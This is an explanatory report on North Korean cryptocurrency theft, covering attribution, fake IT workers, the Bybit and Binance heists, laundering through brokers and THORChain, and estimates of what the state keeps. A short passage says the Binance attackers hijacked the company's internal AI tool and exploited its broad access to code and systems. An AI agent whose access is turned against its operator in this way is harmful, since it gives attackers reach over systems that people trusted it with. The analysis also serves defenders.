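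The 2024 figure is the most carefully compiled of these. The MSMT lists each theft by date, victim and amount, values it at the time it occurred, and leaves out cases it could not attribute to North Korea with high certainty. Three companies lost 70% of the total: the gaming company PlayDapp, the Indian exchange WazirX and the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin, which closed as a result.

### How investigators attribute a theft

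A blockchain records where stolen coins go but not who stole them. Tracing firms start by grouping addresses that probably have the same owner. If one transaction spends coins from several addresses, for example, whoever made it normally had the keys to all of them. Analysts then follow the coins from a new theft. If the coins reach an address that also received coins from an earlier North Korean theft, the same people were probably behind both. This inference can be wrong, because a professional launderer may work for more than one gang.

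Other evidence comes from the victim's computers. Mandiant and similar firms look for malicious programs and servers that they know from previous attacks. Governments add intelligence, which they rarely publish. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Ronin theft about two weeks after Sky Mavis disclosed it, but outsiders could check only the blockchain evidence.

Analysts who agree on the facts can still reach different totals because they require different levels of certainty. Chainalysis counted $1.34 billion over 47 thefts in 2024, more than the MSMT did, although the two worked together on the MSMT's list. Chainalysis also later cut its total for 2023 from about $1 billion to $661 million. The MSMT said the 2024 total was about 50% higher than the 2023 total, which implies a 2023 total near $790 million.

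A single disputed theft can change estimates of how much North Korea stole. In January 2018 thieves took about $530 million from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange. Some investigators blamed North Korea, while others pointed to malware associated with Russian-speaking criminals.

These totals are also less independent than they look. The UN panel and the MSMT both drew on private firms that sell tracing and security services, and those firms benefit from alarming numbers. But anyone can check on the ledger that the coins left the victim's address, which limits exaggeration and leaves doubt mostly about who took them.

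### IT workers under false names

Thousands of North Koreans earn money for the state by posing as other nationals, such as Americans, and doing ordinary programming jobs for foreign companies. The UN has banned the employment of North Koreans abroad, but a company can't obey the ban if it doesn't know that a worker is North Korean.

CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* describes how North Korean IT workers get remote jobs. The worker applies with a forged identity and résumé. If the company wants a video interview, an accomplice may appear on camera, or the worker may use software to change his face and voice. The company then sends a laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. In the United States, the address is often a "laptop farm", where an accomplice keeps dozens of laptops running so that workers in China or North Korea can control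 them remotely. One woman in Arizona ran a farm that helped North Koreans get jobs at more than 300 American companies. The scheme brought in over $17 million, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

CSIS estimates that these workers together earned $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024. The top of that range looks high. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* quotes MSMT figures of $3,500 to $10,000 a month for a typical worker. Even at the higher wage, it would take about 6,700 workers to earn $800 million a year. The MSMT counts only 1,000 to 1,500 in China, where most of those abroad live, and the Panel of Experts had earlier reported an estimate of about 4,000 in total, a quarter of them inside North Korea. Some workers hold several jobs at once and earn far more than the typical wage, but the lower half of the range is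 more plausible.

The state takes most of the workers' wages, up to 90% according to the US Treasury. The Panel of Experts reported that low earners keep about 10% and the best earners about 30%. If the state's share is between 70% and 90%, the CSIS range implies $245 million to $720 million a year for the government, before it pays accomplices and the workers' living costs.

38 North criticizes the MSMT for treating these workers as a branch of the hacking program. It argues that they are a separate business with its own organization and finances, and that combining the two obscures why the business is so persistent. It cites the 2024 theft of $62.5 million from Munchables, a cryptocurrency game. The thieves, who were probably IT workers, had trouble moving the coins, showed little skill at laundering, and eventually returned the money.

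The MSMT's own list supports this criticism. It attributes nine of the 2024 thefts to IT workers, but these came to only $23 million, about 2% of the year's total. Even the low estimate for wages is at least ten times as much. However, Clifford and colleagues found that fake IT workers and hacking teams often connect to the internet through the same relay points, and 38 North accepts that some workers have taken part in serious thefts. For anyone trying to stop the money, how it arrives matters more than this overlap. Employers and payment companies can do much more about wages than about stolen cryptocurrency, because wages come in small, regular payments through ordinary payroll systems.

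### The claims about half of income and 40% of weapons spending

Two widely cited figures on North Korean hacking come from the Panel of Experts' report of March 2024, which attributes them to two UN member states it does not name. As DW quotes the report, one state said that malicious cyber activity produces about 50% of North Korea's foreign-currency income. The other said that illicit cyber activity pays for 40% of the country's programs for weapons of mass destruction.

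The first was very probably the United States. In June 2023 a senior Biden administration official gave the same figure to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea Makes 50% of Income from Cyber-Attacks*. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S. to Crack Down on North Korea's Escalating Cybertheft* also attributes the figure to the United States.

The source of the 40% figure is still unknown. The nearest public statements came from Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official, who was talking only about missiles. In July 2022 she said cybercrime supplied up to a third of the missile program's funds, according to NK News' *Cyberattacks furnish third of funds for North Korean missiles* (2022). Ten months later she said half, as Lyngaas reported in *Half of North Korean missile program funded by cyberattacks and crypto theft*. NK News' *Cybercrime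 funds half of North Korea's missile program, US official says* reports that she did not elaborate.

Nobody has published the calculation behind any of these percentages. Calculating theft's share of foreign-currency income requires an estimate of all such income, including smuggled coal and workers' wages, while calculating its share of weapons spending requires an estimate of what the weapons cost, which no outsider knows well. It also isn't clear which years the claims cover, whether they include IT workers' wages, or whether they count stolen coins at their value when taken or at what North Korea finally received for them.

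The 50% claim is plausible for 2022 and 2023, when lawful exports were very small. The MSMT later estimated that thefts made up about a third of foreign-currency income in 2024, less than in 2023 because North Korea was earning more from Russia. That implies total foreign-currency income of about $3.6 billion for 2024. But the United States belongs to the MSMT, so the estimate is hardly independent confirmation, and it doesn't account for losses in laundering.

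The 40% claim has a more basic problem, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a government earns $500 million from theft and $500 million from coal, and spends $400 million on missiles and $600 million on everything else. An accountant could attribute all of the missile spending to theft, or none of it, depending on how he matched income to expenses. No one can tell what the stolen money bought unless the government accounts for it separately.

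According to the MSMT, the ministry that runs North Korea's nuclear program has its own IT workers, and so does the department in charge of missile production. An agency that earns its own foreign currency can probably spend some of it directly on parts. But the intelligence bureau carries out the largest thefts, and there is no public record of how the government divides that money.

Without the stolen money, North Korea would probably have protected its weapons program and cut other imports first, as it did when it closed its border in 2020. It had carried out all six of its nuclear tests by September 2017, when it had barely begun to steal cryptocurrency. Still, even the lowest estimate of what it stole in 2022 is about equal to the $600 million or so that the weapons program may cost in a year, and only part of that cost is in foreign currency.

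## The Bybit and Binance thefts: how much North Korea kept

North Korea may keep far less than its victims lose. The two largest thefts give the best evidence of how much it keeps, because investigators tracked the coins from the first hours and published running counts. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026.

### How the hackers robbed Bybit

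Dubai-based Bybit kept much of its customers' ether in a cold wallet, and several employees had to sign each transfer out of it. Bybit managed the wallet with software from another company, Safe, and the hackers attacked Safe first. They tricked one of Safe's developers into running a malicious program and used his computer to get into the company's cloud systems. They then altered the web page where Safe's customers review their transactions, but in a way that left it working normally for everyone except Bybit.

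On 21 February 2025 Bybit's staff prepared a routine transfer out of the cold wallet. The page showed them the transfer they expected but sent their signing devices a different instruction, which gave the hackers control of the wallet. The devices displayed this instruction as code that few people could have read, and the employees approved it. The hackers then took about 401,000 ether and some 113,000 tokens representing ether deposited elsewhere.

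*The Bybit Hack*, by the American blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, reports clear overlaps between the wallets used in this theft and those used in earlier North Korean thefts. On 26 February, the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft.

### Where the Bybit money went

The price of ether fell by roughly a tenth in the five days after the theft. Fortune (2025) reported a larger loss, with 410,000 ether falling from $1.5 billion to $1 billion, but the $1.5 billion included the other stolen tokens.

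Freezes took much less than that. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on 4 March that 77% of the stolen money was still traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% was frozen. By 21 April, about 69% was traceable, about 28% had gone dark and just under 4%, or about $54 million, was frozen.

"Traceable" means only that investigators could see which addresses held the coins. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can freeze them at an address the thief controls. Investigators have to wait until the coins reach a company willing to freeze them. The hackers avoided such companies by using THORChain, a service that swaps coins between blockchains without checking who its users are. Zhou said in April that the hackers had converted about 84% of the stolen ether, worth $1.2 billion, into bitcoin through THORChain.

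Security firms later estimated that the thieves had laundered more than $1 billion of the Bybit money, according to Coin360, a cryptocurrency news and price site. North Korea and its launderers may therefore have kept up to 96% of what the hackers took, before price changes and the launderers' fees. In one of the few early recoveries, the project behind the deposit tokens got back 15,000 of them, worth about $43 million, because it could block their withdrawal.

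### The Binance theft

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. On 29 October 2026 hackers moved about $6.36 billion out of its wallets on ten blockchains, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026). TRM Labs thinks they had compromised the system that signs withdrawals from Binance's hot wallets. Computers sign most of these withdrawals automatically, so hackers who control the system don't have to deceive an employee at the last step, as they had to at Bybit.

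Other estimates of the loss are close to this one. Binance put it at about $6.3 billion and Chainalysis at $5.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026). The firms may have priced the coins at different times or counted different transfers.

Binance published its own account on 3 November. The attack began in June, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The hackers got into one software engineer's computer through a fake job interview and into another's through software hidden in an advertisement. They then used a third engineer's computer to take the money. Binance noticed the theft the same day and began to lock down its systems, but the hackers were still removing coins nearly four hours after they started.

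According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems and cancelled the engineers' credentials. All of this comes from Binance, which has reason to stress the attackers' patience and say less about its own weaknesses.

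Within days, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, the group it also blames for the Bybit theft. But President Trump said on 31 October that the United States did not yet know whether North Korea was responsible and would raise it with Pyongyang if so (Lee, 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*). North Korea denies any involvement.

### How much AI contributed

The main new element in the Binance theft seems to be the hijacked AI tool, which belonged to the victim. North Korean hackers had been using fake job offers for years. The Bybit hackers also began by deceiving a software developer, and they took $1.5 billion without a hijacked AI tool.

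Internal AI tools are still a weakness. Companies often let them read code and operate internal systems so they can do an engineer's work. A hacker who takes over such a tool may get the same access without breaking into each system separately.

North Korean hackers use AI, though it is hard to tell how much it helps them. In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized cloud systems behind a scheme called FaceStealer, which had brought in more than $400 million. The scheme's methods are more ordinary than the announcement's label for it, "Super Intelligence-Enabled", suggests. As Greig (2026) explained in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, the hackers hijack a person's account and use it to invite someone that person knows to a video meeting. They play recordings of earlier victims so that the meeting looks full, pretend there is a problem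 with the sound, and offer a "fix" that infects the new victim's computer. In some cases they also used AI to make fake videos of well-known people in the industry. An FBI agent said it was unclear whether the scheme had played any part in the Binance theft.

The other evidence is thinner. Fortune (2025) reported that North Korean IT workers at cryptocurrency companies had used AI to hide their locations. In April 2026 TRM Labs wrote that its analysts had "begun to speculate" that the hackers were using AI to plan complicated thefts. According to Greig, several security firms also describe the laundering of the Binance money as unusually automated. Automation could help a great deal with laundering because it involves tens of thousands of small transactions.

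### Frozen, seized and returned money

Stablecoin issuers froze about $2.4 billion of the Binance money within a day (White, *It's always North Korea*, 2026). Frozen coins stay at the thief's address, but the issuer blocks that address from sending them. The US Secret Service says its investigators were identifying and freezing stolen funds within minutes of the hack. The frozen amount rose to more than $2.7 billion by 12 November (The Korea Times, *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency*, 2026) and to about $2.85 billion by 27 November (AsiaOne, *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*, 2026).

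This is about 45% of the total, compared with 4% at Bybit. A Justice Department official said the government had helped to halt "about half" of the theft immediately, which slightly overstates the share. The improvement is probably due mainly to what the hackers stole. Bybit's cold wallet held almost nothing but ether and tokens linked to it, while Binance's hot wallets held billions of dollars in stablecoins. Faster cooperation must also have helped, because thieves usually exchange stolen stablecoins for other coins as soon as they can.

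Seizing frozen money requires a court's approval. On 12 November the Justice Department announced that it had permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money. This sum is part of the frozen $2.7 billion, so adding the two would count it twice (Stone 2026, *Binance Hack Money*).

On 23 November the Justice Department filed a forfeiture suit for over $1.1 billion in cryptocurrency. If it wins, the government will own the coins and can pass them on to the victim. The department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) says it had already restrained them. Casiano's *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (2026) reports that they are all USDC, one of the two largest stablecoins. The other frozen money, about $1.6 billion, appears to stay frozen only as long as the issuers keep their blocks in place.

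Binance seems to have gotten very little back. Stone reported in mid-November that Binance had received nothing and that the government had announced no date for returning the money. A week later, Binance would not confirm how much it had received, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The Justice Department has said that over $2.9 billion has been frozen, seized "and/or" returned, but that total doesn't separate the three. It is only about $50 million higher than what the issuers had frozen, so any returns were probably small.

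Binance's customers lost much less than these figures suggest, because the exchange itself had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 3 November, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). Any money the government recovers would therefore mostly repay Binance.

### What the launderers have moved

THORChain was again the main route. Chainalysis and Elliptic, a British tracing firm, estimate that more than $600 million of the Binance money had passed through it by late November, though Elliptic warns that some coins may have gone through more than once. On 31 October the FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked the people who run THORChain's computers to block them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to single out a service.

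The request evidently failed. According to its website, THORChain does not censor transactions, and TRM Labs estimates that the service earned up to $1 million in fees from swapping the stolen money. Chad Barraford, one of its founders, said that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed. In 2005 a warning from the US Treasury made banks across Asia drop North Korean customers, because those banks needed dollar accounts in New York. The same threat does not work against THORChain, which needs no such account.

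The launderers also sent $342 million through coinjoins, according to Elliptic. In a coinjoin, many people combine their bitcoin in one transaction and receive the same amounts at new addresses, so an observer can't easily tell whose coins went where. Five days earlier, on 22 November, Radar Digital had reported Elliptic's figure as $149 million. The $342 million may overlap with the THORChain figure, because a launderer can turn ether into bitcoin on THORChain and then put that bitcoin through a coinjoin.

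Greig reports that Elliptic found the launderers also create worthless tokens and trade them against stolen coins in a shared pool on an automated exchange. One wallet can pay stolen coins into the pool and a different wallet can take them out, so the ledger shows no direct payment between the two. North Korea had tried something similar with the Bybit money.

EconoTimes reported that on Tron, a blockchain much used for stablecoins, the thieves exchanged Tron's own currency for stablecoins and deposited them with automated lending and trading services. This is an odd choice because issuers can freeze stablecoins, but nobody can freeze Tron's own currency in the same way. The thieves may have expected issuers to be reluctant to freeze a pool that also holds other people's money.

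### What North Korea may keep

On 22 November, about $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft, according to Radar Digital. TRM Labs had put the figure at $2.4 billion. The thieves had already moved the rest elsewhere, except for the money that had been frozen.

| Status of the Binance money, late November 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stolen | $6.3 billion |
| Frozen | $2.85 billion |
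| Part of the frozen money under US court orders | $1.2 billion |
| Unfrozen, in wallets linked to the theft | $2.35 billion |
| Moved on from those wallets | About $1.1 billion |
| Returned to Binance | Not published, probably small |

These counts come from different firms and dates, so they are accurate only to within perhaps $200 million. Based on them, North Korea and its launderers may keep between $1.1 billion, if investigators freeze everything in the known wallets, and $3.5 billion, if they freeze nothing more.

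The result will probably be near the top of that range. The issuers have presumably frozen most of the stablecoins they could reach, so what remains must be mostly coins that nobody can freeze directly. At Bybit, the frozen share hardly rose after the first weeks. If investigators catch another 4% of the unfrozen Binance money, North Korea and its launderers would still have about $3.3 billion. That is more than twice the entire Bybit theft, even though a much larger share of the money was frozen than at Bybit.

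A smaller theft in April 2026 followed a similar pattern. Hackers took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency investment service. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) reports that $75 million of it, about a quarter, was frozen on one blockchain. The thieves then laundered stolen money through THORChain.

These sums are the market value of the coins. North Korea will receive less than that in spendable money, depending on what its launderers charge. Michael Barnhart, a specialist on North Korean hacking at the security firm DTEX, says that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* also describes North Korea outsourcing the laundering to Chinese brokers and underground banks. If the launderers paid a lump sum for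 the Binance coins, North Korea may already have its money, and only the launderers would lose money if the coins were later frozen.

Redbord expects the laundering to take months or even years, but he points out that North Korea would profit hugely from cashing out even a small part of the haul. The lower figure of $1.1 billion is almost twice what the weapons program may cost in a year, and the upper figure would cover five or six years of the program.

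### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Chainalysis counted $2.02 billion in North Korean thefts for 2025, nearly 60% of all cryptocurrency stolen that year (Tom's Hardware, 2025). TRM Labs also attributes well over half of the year's thefts to North Korea, but it counted $2.7 billion stolen worldwide, compared with Chainalysis's $3.4 billion.

For 2026, TRM Labs counted $577 million from January to April. That is the sum of just two thefts, the one from KelpDAO and another of $285 million from the trading service Drift. *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, by the security firm CertiK, gives a slightly higher figure of $621 million, apparently for the part of the year before the Binance theft. Adding TRM's two figures gives

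$0.58 billion + $6.36 billion ≈ $6.9 billion.

With Chainalysis's lower estimate for Binance, the 2026 total is about $6.5 billion. Both totals leave out smaller thefts after April, and the year has a few weeks left. North Korean hackers stole about as much in 2026 as in all previous years together, for which Chainalysis had counted $6.75 billion. The combined total is now over $13 billion, more than the roughly $11 billion the nuclear and missile programs may have cost since they began, though North Korea never received all of it.

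The yearly totals depend heavily on single thefts. Without Bybit, the 2025 total would have been about $500 million, less than half of what Chainalysis counted for 2024. Without Binance, the 2026 total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis's 2026 average of $186 million per suspected North Korean attack is therefore misleading. It implies about 35 attacks for a total of $6.5 billion, but three of them brought in nearly all the money. North Korea seems able to count on a few hundred million dollars a year, with an occasional theft several times larger that it can't budget for in advance.

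### The Binance theft and the size of the economy

Lee puts the Binance theft at 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product (GDP) in 2025, while AsiaOne puts it at around a sixth. The amounts stolen are almost the same in both calculations, so the difference must come from the estimates of GDP:

$6.36 billion ÷ 0.22 ≈ $29 billion

$6.3 billion × 6 ≈ $38 billion.

The Bank of Korea's estimate of national income, $33.8 billion, falls between them and gives 19%. The bank works in South Korean won and publishes figures both at current prices and adjusted for inflation. A different series or exchange rate could easily produce a gap this large. North Korea's economy is so poorly measured that neither percentage is clearly wrong.

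Both comparisons understate the theft's importance. Most of North Korea's GDP is food, housing, local goods and government services that it can't sell abroad, while stolen coins can buy foreign goods once somebody converts them. Foreign-currency income is the better comparison, and the MSMT's figures imply it was about $3.6 billion in 2024. The unfrozen part of the Binance money is worth nearly that much, and about seven times what North Korea earned from recorded exports of goods in 2025.

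### What might have prevented the thefts

In *The Largest Crypto Heist in History Could Have Been Avoided* (2026), Nikita Shah of CSIS argues that the Binance theft was avoidable and asks what would make policymakers take such threats seriously. South Korea is still drafting a general law on digital assets, although hackers have repeatedly attacked its exchanges.

Michael O'Loughlin, a board member of the industry group Blockchain Ireland, thinks technical protection alone is not enough, because thieves may need only one person with the right access. Both big thefts fit this view, since they began with hackers deceiving software developers, who are easy to find online and are used to installing new programs.

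If some employee will always fall for a trick, an exchange also has to limit how much one compromised computer can do. Bybit's staff could have checked each large transaction on a separate system that did not rely on Safe's web page. Binance could have kept less money in hot wallets, or set its signing system to stop automatically after an unusual volume of withdrawals. The hackers took $6.3 billion in about four hours, an average of some $26 million a minute. An automatic stop after ten minutes might have saved most of the money, unless the hackers took the largest sums first.

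Speed matters even more at smaller services. According to TRM Labs, the Drift hackers prepared for months and then emptied the service in about 12 minutes, which left almost no time for anyone to notice and react. A compulsory delay on large withdrawals would have given Drift that time, but customers choose these services partly because they can withdraw their money immediately.

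## Turning stolen cryptocurrency into currency and goods

Sellers of petroleum and missile components typically refuse cryptocurrency, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Rep Charged*. North Korea therefore has to find someone who will buy its stolen coins with ordinary money, and then a company that can spend that money without revealing that North Korea is the customer.

Without that help, stolen coins can be almost worthless. The thieves who robbed the game Munchables in 2024 cashed out only $6,220 of their $62.5 million before giving up and returning the money, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The fastest services for moving the coins to another blockchain accepted only about $11,000 at a time, and the alternative required a 14-day wait.

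### From stolen coins to yuan

The MSMT describes the usual process in nine steps, several of which repeat. The thieves exchange what they stole for coins that no issuer can freeze, mainly bitcoin. They often use mixers, services that pool many people's coins so that observers lose track of who owns which. They may hold the bitcoin for months. To cash out, they exchange it for USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Tether, and send that to an over-the-counter broker, usually in China. The broker keeps a cut and pays out the rest in yuan, often into bank accounts that North Koreans control through cards from UnionPay, China's main card network.

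The broker can profit because other people want the coins. Chinese citizens may normally convert only $50,000 worth of yuan into foreign currency each year. Someone who wants to move more abroad can pay a broker in yuan and receive stablecoins or dollars elsewhere, and the broker can use that yuan to pay the North Koreans. 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* calls these mirror payments. No money has to cross a border, so no bank sees a foreign transfer to question. Brokers also pay in cash or goods. They serve many other criminals, as Lawfare's *The World’s Underground Bankers* points out, so North Korea did not have to build this system itself.

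Converting stolen cryptocurrency takes a great deal of labor. For *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, Owen and També (2026) drew on 25 interviews with investigators, exchanges, banks and officials. They report that launderers split the money into amounts as small as $30,000 so that they would lose little in a freeze. At that size, selling the roughly $1.4 billion that North Korea kept from the Bybit theft would take about 47,000 transactions. The launderers use accounts in other people's names, often in the Philippines, Indonesia or China. At one company, a customer whose account was in an Indonesian woman's name complained in Korean about a delayed transaction.

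### How fast North Korea can cash out

North Korea used to take years to sell stolen coins. In 2022 it still had about $170 million in unlaundered coins, some stolen in 2017, according to a tracing firm cited by 38 North. CoinDesk's *How North Korea Launders Billions in Stolen Crypto* (2025) reported that, after the Bybit theft, Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expected the amount stolen to make laundering difficult.

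Yet the MSMT thinks North Korea had probably cashed out all the Bybit money by September 2025, seven months after the theft. That can't include the roughly 4% that companies had frozen, but the rest comes to about $200 million a month. At that rate, cashing out the $3.3 billion that may escape freezing after the Binance theft would take about 16 months.

The evidence for this speed is thin. The MSMT gives details of only two large cash-outs, over $100 million through a broker in Hong Kong and at least $60 million through one in Russia, some of it from other thefts. Together they account for little more than a tenth of the Bybit money. The claim about the rest is a government assessment that outsiders can't check. It may also count coins that launderers had bought from North Korea but not yet resold.

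### The Chinese banks

The MSMT says in its summary that North Korea used at least 15 Chinese banks to launder money from thefts and IT work. The body of the report lists 18, including the country's four largest: the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the Agricultural Bank of China, China Construction Bank and the Bank of China. A few are small lenders near the North Korean border. The MSMT says most of the activity goes through the largest banks.

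This does not show that the banks knew. Banco Delta Asia in Macau had dealt with North Korean companies under their own names. But most of the accounts here are in the names of Chinese citizens, and a bank that issues a card to a citizen may not know that a North Korean is using it. The US can punish foreign banks that *knowingly* handle significant North Korean trade, but that knowledge would be hard to prove in these cases.

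The Chinese government has less excuse for not acting. MSMT members say that since 2023 they have repeatedly given it information about brokers, including names, identity documents and bank account numbers. China did not indicate that it had acted on it.

### Sim Hyon Sop and his brokers

The most detailed public case of stolen cryptocurrency being turned into goods involves Sim Hyon Sop, a representative of North Korea's Foreign Trade Bank. He worked in Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Wanted by the FBI for $7 million*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Emirates revoked his visa in 2019, but the pandemic delayed his departure by nearly three years. The US Treasury believes he then moved to Dandong, a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

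American prosecutors charged Sim in April 2023 with using stolen cryptocurrency to buy goods for North Korea's government. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Representative Charged in Crypto Laundering Conspiracies*, Sim gave payment instructions to someone known only by the online name "Jammy Chen", who recruited two over-the-counter brokers, Wu Huihui and Cheng Hung Man. The brokers found front companies in Hong Kong that looked like ordinary trading companies and paid the sellers in US dollars. Wu lived in Jinan, in eastern China, and Cheng in Hong Kong, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Foreign Trade Bank Rep Charged*.

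North Korea bought ordinary goods in 2018, including tobacco and communications equipment, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Indicts Four Men in Scheme to Launder Cryptocurrency for North Korea* (2023), which calls the sums "relatively modest". Owen and També list who was paid: a tobacco business in the Emirates, a licensed tobacco manufacturer in Bulgaria, and two people with accounts in Thailand, for a "communication device". Korea JoongAng Daily adds that Sim allegedly bought helicopters, but it does not give a model, price or delivery date.

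Several other sums attached to Sim's name have nothing to do with stolen coins:

- **IT workers' wages.** The New York Times reports that about $12 million passed through Sim's cryptocurrency wallet in a scheme involving IT workers. SecurityWeek puts his alleged laundering at over $15 million between August 2021 and March 2023. The government froze $7.74 million in connection with the case and later sued to keep it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department Files Civil Forfeiture Complaint Against More Than $7.74 Million Laundered*. It may therefore have caught about half of the money.
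- **Leaf tobacco.** In a separate case, prosecutors say that Sim and Chinese partners used front companies and false papers to buy tobacco for North Korea's state cigarette makers. American banks unknowingly processed at least 310 of these payments, worth about $74 million. The trade brought in up to $700 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Sim Hyon-Sop, et al*.

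The second case explains why a government short of foreign currency would spend stolen money on tobacco. If the top estimate is right, each dollar spent on imported leaf brought in more than nine dollars of revenue.

Sim's bank, the Foreign Trade Bank, had been buying goods this way long before it handled cryptocurrency. In *28 North Korean and 5 Chinese Bankers Accused*, Babchinetskaya (2020) describes an earlier indictment that accused people working for the bank of moving $2.5 billion through more than 250 front companies. Cryptocurrency gave this network a new source of money, but the network still bought goods with dollars from front companies' accounts.

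All of this comes from indictments, which are only accusations. None of the defendants was in American custody when prosecutors announced the charges. The U.S. Treasury announced sanctions on Sim, Wu and Cheng the same day in *Treasury Targets Actors Facilitating Illicit DPRK Financial Activity*, but 38 North cites reports that the two brokers were still converting stolen coins six months later. In December 2024 the United States sanctioned two more Chinese nationals and a company in the Emirates, Green Alpine Trading, for allegedly laundering money in Sim's network there. The FBI offers $7 million for information leading to Sim's arrest. China's foreign ministry told The Wall Street Journal that it knew nothing of his activities and opposed unilateral American sanctions.

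### The Huione Group in Cambodia

Huione Group was a Cambodian conglomerate whose payment company, Huione Pay, let customers exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money at branches across the country. FinCEN found that the group had received at least $37.6 million in cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea. The MSMT reports that a North Korean with close ties to his country's main intelligence agency dealt with Huione Pay officials between 2022 and 2024. He met at least one of them regularly, and the officials knew of his ties.

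Three MSMT governments complained to Cambodia about Huione Pay in late 2024. Cambodia's central bank then refused to renew the company's license, but it kept operating. In May 2025 FinCEN proposed cutting the whole Huione group off from American banks under section 311, the power it had used against Banco Delta Asia, and it finalized the ban that October. Owen and També report that the central bank announced the liquidation of Huione Pay in December 2025.

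Huione Pay was easier to stop than THORChain, the coin-swapping service that ignored the FBI, because it had a regulator, physical branches and customers who wanted ordinary money. But closing it left other ways to launder money. Another Huione business ran a marketplace on the messaging service Telegram where sellers openly advertised money laundering. Elliptic traced coins from the 2024 WazirX theft to private deals there and on a rival marketplace, Xinbi. The terms are secret, but North Korea may have received cash. Telegram removed Huione's marketplace in May 2025, but North Korea still had its brokers in China, Hong Kong and Russia.

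### Paying directly in stablecoins

North Korea would not need brokers if sellers accepted its coins. The MSMT says that since at least 2023 North Korean officials, including some from the 221 General Bureau, the country's main arms dealer, have been trying to use USDT as ordinary money. The MSMT calls these deals "procurement-related", but several are sales by North Korea, and most were only planned or attempted.

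| Date | Goods | North Korea's role | Value | What the MSMT reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Several tons of gold | Seller | About $300 million | An agent sought a buyer |
| Late 2024 | Portable air-defense missiles for a buyer in Sudan | Seller | Over $10 million | A contract, but no delivery |
| January 2025 | Military radios and ground radar for a customer in Laos | Seller | Not given | A sale, paid partly in USDT |
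| 2024 | Russian fuel | Buyer | Not given | An attempt to pay |
| 2025 | An armored vehicle | Buyer | Nearly $1 million | An intention to buy |
| Not given | Copper, which is used in ammunition | Unclear | Not given | USDT used, with no details |

Only the sale to Laos is clearly complete. The copper deal may be too, but the MSMT doesn't say who sold the copper, how much, or when. So there is no well-documented case of North Korea completing a purchase of military goods with stablecoins.

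38 North expects more of these payments because they avoid the trouble of cashing out. Stablecoins are easier to move than suitcases of cash, but anyone who accepts USDT from North Korea risks having Tether freeze it. Selling missiles or gold for USDT also leaves North Korea with more coins to spend or convert. The state may be content to save some of them, since its First Credit Bank already keeps reserves in dozens of cryptocurrency wallets, according to the MSMT.

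### How much is lost on the way

Nobody has published a reliable figure for what North Korea's brokers charge. The MSMT mentions losses from fees, operating costs, falling prices and seizures without estimating any of them. Like 38 North, Owen and També report that launderers buy stolen coins at a discount, but neither source says how large the discount is.

The closest thing to a figure for laundering losses comes from the security researcher Tay Monahan. According to CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion*, she attributed about $1.8 billion in thefts from exchanges to North Korea and estimated that it could have laundered up to $1.5 billion of that after freezes and fees. That would be a loss of at least a sixth, but some of the difference may be coins that the thieves had not yet moved, and the estimate may not include the brokers' discount.

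Competition among brokers and strong demand for dollars in China may keep the discount small. But brokers may want a large discount because one who pays up front loses the whole payment if an issuer then freezes the coins, and issuers froze about 45% of the Binance money. Very large thefts may also push the price down, because North Korea needs more buyers at once.

The table shows what North Korea would receive at three possible rates of loss, calculated from the amounts left after freezes. It does not account for changes in coin prices.

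| Combined fees and discount | Bybit ($1.44 billion left) | Binance ($3.3 billion left) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 30% | $1.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 50% | $0.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

The range is wide, but if a year of the weapons program costs about $600 million, either theft would pay for more than a year even at 50%. Brokers would have to take more than four-fifths of the remaining Binance money to bring it below that amount.

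### Finding a seller

Once a broker has paid, North Korea still needs someone to sell it the goods and a government that allows the sale or fails to notice it. Most of the brokers and front companies in these cases worked from mainland China, Hong Kong, Cambodia or the United Arab Emirates. American investigators identified many of them but could rarely arrest anyone because local authorities did not act.

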